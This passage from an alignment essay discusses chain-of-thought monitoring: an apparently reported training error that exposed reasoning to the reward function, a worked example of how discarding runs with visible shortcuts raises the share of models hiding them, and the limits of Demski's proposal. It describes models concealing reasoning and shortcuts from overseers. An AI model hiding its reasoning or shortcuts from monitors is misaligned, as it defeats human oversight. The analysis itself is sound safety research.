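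Reliably hiding the reasoning from the reward function is also hard. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

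Developers who don't train on the reasoning can still read it and act on what they find, such as by fixing a faulty test or discarding a training run. This applies much less optimisation pressure than penalising every answer, but it still selects for clean-looking reasoning. Suppose half of all runs produce an honest model, 45% produce one that discusses its shortcuts openly, and 5% produce one that hides them. Discarding every run with visible shortcuts raises the share of honest models to 91%, but also raises the share that hide their shortcuts to 9%. Unlike a penalty during training, discarding runs doesn't train any model to hide its shortcuts.

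These problems don't refute Demski's proposal, which assumes much better tools for seeing inside a system. *Learning Normativity* calls it unrealistic to expect people to provide the necessary feedback without such tools. The tools would still have to be hard to fool, since penalising what they detect could favour reasoning they miss. If people can understand only simple examples, the system also has to generalise from them to reasoning nobody can follow. For instance, if people label only crude examples of manipulation, the system could learn that the crudeness is wrong rather than the manipulation.
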